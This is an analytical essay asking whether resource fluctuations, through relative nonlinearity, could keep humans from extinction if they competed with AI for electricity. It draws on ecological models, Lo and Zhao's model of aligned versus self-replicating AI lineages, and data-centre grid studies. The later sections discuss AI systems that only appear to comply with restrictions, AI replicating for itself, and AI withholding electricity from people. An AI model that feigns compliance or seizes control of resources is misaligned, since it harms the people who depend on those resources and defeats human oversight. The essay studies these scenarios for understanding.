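Long records alone cannot establish relative nonlinearity. *Time-varying interactions drive species coexistence via rainfall variation*, a 2025 preprint, follows annual plants for nine years and links variable rainfall to more diverse communities. Van Dyke used 15 years of field data to show that species do best in different years. Such differences are an ingredient of the storage effect, but they do not show how a species responds to a fluctuating resource or changes it.

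In *Does relative nonlinearity of competition stabilize coexistence*, Balzer (2011) proposed a study that covers much of the first and third parts. It exposed single-species stands of two Californian grasses, *Avena barbata* and *Bromus diandrus*, to a gradient from very low to very high rainfall. In preliminary results, *Avena*'s response to soil moisture was slightly saturating and *Bromus*'s was slightly accelerating. Water use rose in proportion to plant growth, so *Avena* should increase fluctuations in the remaining water and *Bromus* should reduce them. Each grass might therefore create conditions that favour the other, as the mechanism requires. Balzer had not yet measured germination, and would have predicted coexistence from a fitted model instead of testing it with an invasion in the field. Both curves bent only slightly, so soil moisture would have to fluctuate widely for relative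 nonlinearity to offset more than a small competitive disadvantage.

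## Whether different responses to resource swings could protect humans competing with AI

Relative nonlinearity can sustain a species that would lose to its competitor if their shared resource were steady. If humans and AI systems one day depend on the same limiting resource, and AI can maintain itself on less of it, could fluctuations in the resource keep the human population from dying out?

In the invasion test, AI is the resident and humans are the invader. AI has expanded until its long-run average growth is zero, and the test is whether a small human population would grow, on average, under the conditions AI creates. Lasting coexistence would also require AI to recover when humans dominate, but human survival would not.

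### Translating the model to electricity

Electricity is the most natural example, because every AI system needs it and most people now rely on it.

| In the model | Humans | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Number of people | Computing capacity in operation |
| Resource level, R | Electricity still available to a new user | The same |
| Growth | Births minus deaths | New capacity minus retired capacity |
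| Resource requirement, R* | Level at which births balance deaths | Level at which new capacity just replaces old |

The model fits competition between humans and AI only loosely. A lake can hold leftover nitrate, but supply on a power grid has to match use at every moment, so R has to be something like spare capacity or a low price. Human population doesn't rise with electricity use in any simple way, and birth rates are generally lower in richer countries. Counting human wealth instead of people would make the growth curve more plausible, but the model would then describe the human share of the economy rather than human survival.

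AI is also an unusual population because a data centre without power stops working, but its chips survive and can start again. Human and AI populations change at very different speeds. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) fits between 25 and 120 cycles of AI training and deployment into one human generation.

### What has been written on human–AI coexistence

Lo and Zhao's model, an essay and a forum post come closest to the question. None of them analyses relative nonlinearity.

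Bardi's essay in *The Limits to AIs* starts from the exclusion principle. AI would cover land with solar panels while people need it for crops, and the more efficient user would win. Bardi suggests that the two could coexist in different places, as grass survives above the treeline, where trees cannot grow. Panels work best in deserts, and Bardi estimates that 30–40% of ice-free land is poor for panels but decent for people. AI would eventually prefer space, where a panel receives 1,360 watts per square metre without interruption, against an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. This coexistence depends on using different places and would work just as well if sunlight never varied. The treeline comparison is also inexact, because trees can't live above the line, whereas panels in a cloudy region still work but produce less. Bardi accepts this and relies on AI's preference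 for space to keep it away.

The forum post *What Does an ASI Political Ecology Mean for Human Survival?* suggests that artificial superintelligence (ASI) may develop as an ecology of specialised agents instead of a single system. Modular systems might use less energy, and signals take so long to cross the solar system that distant parts would have to act on their own. In the discussion, the post's author compares this with the paradox of the plankton and asks whether humans could live among many AI agents as one more species. But the paradox is an unexplained observation, so it doesn't supply a mechanism for coexistence. Variety among AI agents wouldn't by itself let humans persist, because humans would still need a positive growth rate with all the agents present. More specialists might use up resources that a single system would have left alone.

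Lo and Zhao offer the most detailed model. Their unit of AI is an instance, which is a fixed amount of computing power, and instances that share software and infrastructure form a lineage. An "aligned" instance spends part of its resources on a service to humans, while a "self-directed" one spends everything on replicating itself. Alignment normally reduces an instance's offspring by a fraction c. But in each AI generation, a failure hits the whole lineage with probability p, and humans may then restore the instances that helped them.

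Natural selection among lineages therefore favours some aligned share, f. Suppose humans restore instances only after failures, identify the aligned ones perfectly, and are the only source of restoration. The favoured share is then p/c, up to a maximum of 1, where p is the probability of a failure in each generation and c is the fraction by which alignment reduces growth. If failures occur in 2% of generations and alignment reduces growth by 10%, a fifth of AI activity would be aligned. Human mistakes and self-repair by AI both lower the share.

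Human growth per generation is

γ + Λ(ν)[fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋]

where γ is human growth without AI, ν is the number of AI instances per person, and Λ is the influence of AI, which rises with ν. β₊ and β₋ are the benefit from aligned activity and the harm from self-directed activity. If AI can outgrow humans without their help, the human population survives when f is above a required share and declines to zero when it is below:

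f_required = (β₋ − γ/Λ_max)/(β₊ + β₋)

Λ_max is the limit of Λ as AI becomes more abundant. If Λ has no limit, and benefit and harm are equally strong, more than half of AI activity must be aligned. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters, and f exceeded the required share in only 2.4% of them. They chose the parameter ranges for illustration and warn against treating the 2.4% as a probability.

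Human growth in this model doesn't depend on a resource level. The formula assumes how AI affects people, so it provides no growth curve g(R), no resource variance and no way to calculate ΔN. Volatility can still help humans in the model, whatever the shape of their response to scarcity, because failures slow the expansion of AI and give humans time to multiply and become more useful to it. AI reached the required share within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of failures. If AI cannot restore itself, human numbers cannot fall to zero, because a shrinking human population can no longer rescue AI from its failures.

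*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) instead describes coexistence as a mutually beneficial relationship under governance. Its main mathematical results are conditions for a stable equilibrium, where relative nonlinearity cannot operate because nothing fluctuates.

### Seven premises

The argument from relative nonlinearity would need all of the following:

1. Humans and AI depend on one shared limiting resource.
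2. Their growth curves cross, so that humans grow faster at some resource level that occurs.
3. The resource fluctuates more when AI dominates than when humans do.
4. Humans gain more from abundance than they lose in scarcity.
5. The gap between the two resource requirements is small enough for realistic swings.
6. AI neither stores the resource nor changes its own response to it.
7. Humans and AI compete only by consuming the resource, without force or control of supply.

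Premise 3 matters for coexistence more than for human survival. If the swings were just as wide when humans dominated, humans would exclude AI.

### Do humans and AI share a limiting resource?

There is some evidence that electricity is becoming such a resource. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) reports that AI data-centre projects are arriving faster than power systems can connect them. In the summer of 2026, *Data center boom collides with record heat, testing power grid* (Wittenberg and Storrow, 2026) described extreme temperatures straining a grid that already had to meet growing demand from data centres.

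However, electricity may be scarce only at certain hours and in certain places. *To Defer or To Shift?* (2026) cites an estimate that the US grid has room for more than 100 gigawatts of new demand without major expansion, but criticizes the estimate for treating AI demand crudely and ignoring transmission limits. People also need food, which AI does not. Human food needs and AI's electricity needs overlap only partly, where solar panels compete with crops for land or both sides bid for the same fuel.

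If this premise is false, people may be better off, because a resource that AI has no use for could sustain them even without fluctuations.

### Needing less is different from always doing better

"AI uses electricity better" may mean that AI has the lower resource requirement, like species 1 in the example with two resource levels. Species 2 needs more but grows faster when the resource is abundant, so wide swings let it recover when it becomes rare. If humans resembled species 2, wide swings in available electricity could protect them.

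Or it may mean that AI grows faster at every resource level. The growth curves then never cross, and no pattern of resource swings can protect humans. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, expects AI that can do everything better than humans, so this second meaning is hard to dismiss. But an AI system could outperform people at every task and still grow slowly when electricity is abundant, for instance if chips took years to make.

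That shortage of chips is the best reason to think the curves might cross in the direction that would protect humans. A data centre with a fixed number of chips can use only so much power, so its response saturates. Over several years, though, its owners can add chips, and twice the power then runs about twice as many copies of a system. Human use of electricity probably saturates more, because the first few kilowatt-hours pump water and keep food cold, while later ones add comfort but do little for survival.

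Under the variance condition, if humans need more of the resource than AI does, they can recover from rarity only if AI's response curve is more saturating than theirs. If the human curve is more saturating, fluctuations in the resource hurt humans.

An invented pair of growth curves shows the effect. AI grows at 0.4R − 0.4, so its R* is 1. Humans grow at 0.6R/(R + 1.2) − 0.3, so their R* is 1.2. The curves cross at a resource level of about 0.89, below which humans have the higher growth rate.

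| Resource alternates between | AI, average growth | Humans, average growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant) | 0 | −0.027 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0 | −0.045 |
| 0.1 and 1.9 | 0 | −0.093 |

Humans lose however large the resource swings are, and they lose fastest when the swings are largest. It is therefore not enough for the growth curves to cross. Humans must also have the advantage when the resource is abundant, which is less likely because their needs saturate.

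### What people lose in scarcity

Suppose again that the resource alternates between a rich and a lean level. AI's average growth is zero, so its gains in rich periods equal its losses in lean ones. Humans can recover only if the ratio of their growth rate in rich periods to their rate of decline in lean periods is higher than AI's. This condition doesn't depend on how long the periods last.

For example, suppose AI capacity grows at 0.7 per year when power is abundant, which doubles it in about a year, and shrinks at 0.2 per year when power is scarce, because nobody replaces worn-out chips. The ratio of its growth rate to its rate of decline is 3.5. A human population that grows at 3% a year when power is abundant, which is fast for a whole country, would have to shrink by less than 0.9% a year when power is scarce to persist.

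Real shortages can be far worse than that. People need a minimum of food every day and, in many places, energy for heating and clean water. A famine can kill within weeks, but even with unlimited food, a human population needs at least a couple of decades to double. Growing at 3% a year, a population that has lost a fifth of its members needs about seven and a half years to recover, while chips left idle during a shortage may lose very little.

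The premise is more plausible for a mild, drawn-out shortage. If expensive electricity lowered birth rates only slightly, the losses in lean periods might be small enough for the premise to hold. People also lived without electricity for most of history, so a lack of it need not be fatal. But if people can maintain their numbers on very little electricity, their requirement is low, and they may be able to persist on a steady supply too, without needing swings to protect them.

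### Gaps of 10 and 100

The earlier calculation of the minimum swing width assumed a saturating resident and a linear invader, which is the arrangement most favourable to humans. The real gap between humans and AI is unknown, but gaps of 10 and 100 give a sense of scale.

Suppose R is the power available per person and humans require 1,000 watts. If humans need 10 times as much as AI, R would have to be about 2,000 watts half the time and 5 watts the other half for the swings to protect them. If they need 100 times as much, the lower level would be 0.05 watts. A human body alone uses about 100 watts, which it gets from food.

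This is less realistic than it looks because it assumes that the human growth rate rises linearly with the resource. Under that assumption, people with almost none of the resource die off only as fast as they multiply when they have twice what they need. If they grow at 3% a year in the rich periods, half of them would still be alive after 23 years with almost nothing. If human growth had a limit, recovery would require even wider swings or be impossible.

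In the same illustration, a fourfold swing is enough when the gap is only 1.25. But AI improves so quickly that the gap might not stay that small for long.

### Do data centres widen the swings or smooth them?

Unlike a living resource, electricity becomes available again as soon as the data centre using it shuts down. Armstrong and McGehee's exclusion proof covers resources of this kind, so AI could not cause lasting cycles just by consuming electricity in an otherwise constant environment. The swings would have to come from outside, through weather or fuel supplies, or from delays. Power stations take years to build, so a rush to build data centres could overshoot the supply, as a predator population overshoots its prey.

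*Grid Demand Flexibility Assessment of AI Data Centers* (2026) points out that AI workloads can cause rapid and substantial fluctuations in power use. This is some evidence that resource swings would be wider under AI, but brief fluctuations have little effect on births or deaths.

However, tests suggest that data centres can adjust their power use to the needs of the grid. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) reports a field demonstration in Phoenix, Arizona, in which software managed a working AI cluster of 256 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The cluster cut its power use by about a quarter for three hours of peak demand and still met its targets for quality of service.

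A cluster in ordinary use may be able to cut its power use by less. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* analysed a production cluster's job records and estimated that operators could immediately cut an average of 3.55 megawatts. That was 12.1% of the power used by the workloads, or about half the share in the Phoenix test, and 6.35% of the whole facility's median power. The records contained no power measurements, so these figures depend on a model of how much electricity each job uses.

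Flexible data centres can also use up surplus power. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that many AI jobs can run more slowly during a shortage instead of stopping, and that operators can move large training jobs to times when renewable power is abundant. Some of that power would otherwise be wasted. A data centre that did both would leave more electricity for others during shortages and less during surpluses, so the resource would fluctuate less.

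Whether this smoothing is good for humans depends on which way their growth curve bends. If they resembled species 2, smoothing would take away their protection. If humans have the more saturating response, which seems more likely, smoothing reduces the harm volatility does to them. AI's flexibility doesn't strengthen the argument from relative nonlinearity in either case.

The evidence is thin. The cuts in these tests last for hours, but human populations respond to conditions over years, and Abrams found that coexistence is usually easier when environmental cycles are much longer than the consumers' doubling times. A proper test of the premise would compare how much the available electricity varies over years in similar regions with many data centres and with few. Even this test would only cover data centres run by people, which may be a poor guide to AI that runs itself.

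### Storage and redesign

In the basic model, consumers take what is available and have no reserves. Data centres already depart from this. The AI Energy Management Alliance, which Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA launched, promotes storage and on-site generation alongside moving work to other times, as *Grid Demand Flexibility Assessment of AI Data Centers* describes. Batteries and fuel tanks would let AI carry a surplus into a shortage, so its growth would depend more on the average supply and less on the swings. (This is different from the storage effect, which needs no stored resource.)

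In the heatwave of July 2026, for example, PJM, which operates the grid in 13 eastern US states and the District of Columbia, expected demand that might break its record of 165,563 megawatts. It had approval to curtail data centres and other large users "as a last resort" (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid*). According to BGR's *Heatwaves Push US To Use Emergency Energy Backups*, the government order would make large facilities run on their own backup power under certain conditions. A data centre can keep computing on backup power, so a drop in its grid demand is poor evidence that AI itself would shrink in a shortage.

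Batteries can store enough energy to cover an evening peak but not a bad decade, and the swings that matter for human population size are long. Long swings, however, give AI time to change its response.

Moving work to times of cheap power is already a change of this kind, because it makes AI's use of electricity rise more and more steeply as supply improves. A consumer with such a response gains directly from fluctuations, as in the model by Abrams and Holt, but here that consumer would be AI. Humans can adjust too, for example by storing food or saving energy, but their biology changes far more slowly than engineers can change a data centre.

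If wide swings in available power leave room for an opportunist, another AI system designed for abundant power could fill that role instead of humans. Lo and Zhao show that a lineage that mixes two behaviours can outgrow a lineage committed to either one, when each behaviour does better in different conditions. Hartig and colleagues' simulations suggest that an intermediate type could also evolve and exclude both extremes.

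### Competition by other means

The calculations so far assume that humans and AI affect each other only by using the resource. One reason to expect this is that fighting harms both sides. *what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do*, another forum post, argues that such relationships overwhelmingly settle into mutualism, conflict avoidance or indifference. It accepts that a worse outcome is possible, and its claim is only about which outcomes are more likely.

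The premise can fail even without violence. Grace lists ordinary means by which more capable agents with different goals could take resources from people, including wages, investment, political strategy and persuasion. These don't depend on how much electricity is available. A person who has lost all income can't buy power even during a glut, so that person and AI face different resource levels.

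*Serious Games* (2025) proposes another model of human–AI competition, the war of attrition, in which both sides keep suffering losses until one withdraws and leaves the resource to the other. The result depends on how much each side values the resource and how much loss it can tolerate, neither of which appears in a growth curve.

Control of supply is the most immediate problem, because it can override the growth curves. *Extreme heat drives record demand threat* (Betz, 2026) describes the American emergency order as authority to reduce power use temporarily at some data centres. The order exempted first responders, air traffic control and water treatment, among other services. People currently decide who gives up power first, and they can protect human needs by rule even if AI has the lower resource requirement.

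Such control has limits. When Lo and Zhao modelled restrictions on the replication of self-directed AI, weak penalties left self-direction advantageous and severe ones favoured systems that only appeared to comply. In their worked example, genuine compliance won only if the penalty removed between about 12% and 56% of a self-directed instance's offspring. If AI systems came to control the electricity supply, they could withhold it from people even when it was abundant. Humans would then gain nothing from those periods, however well they could have used them.
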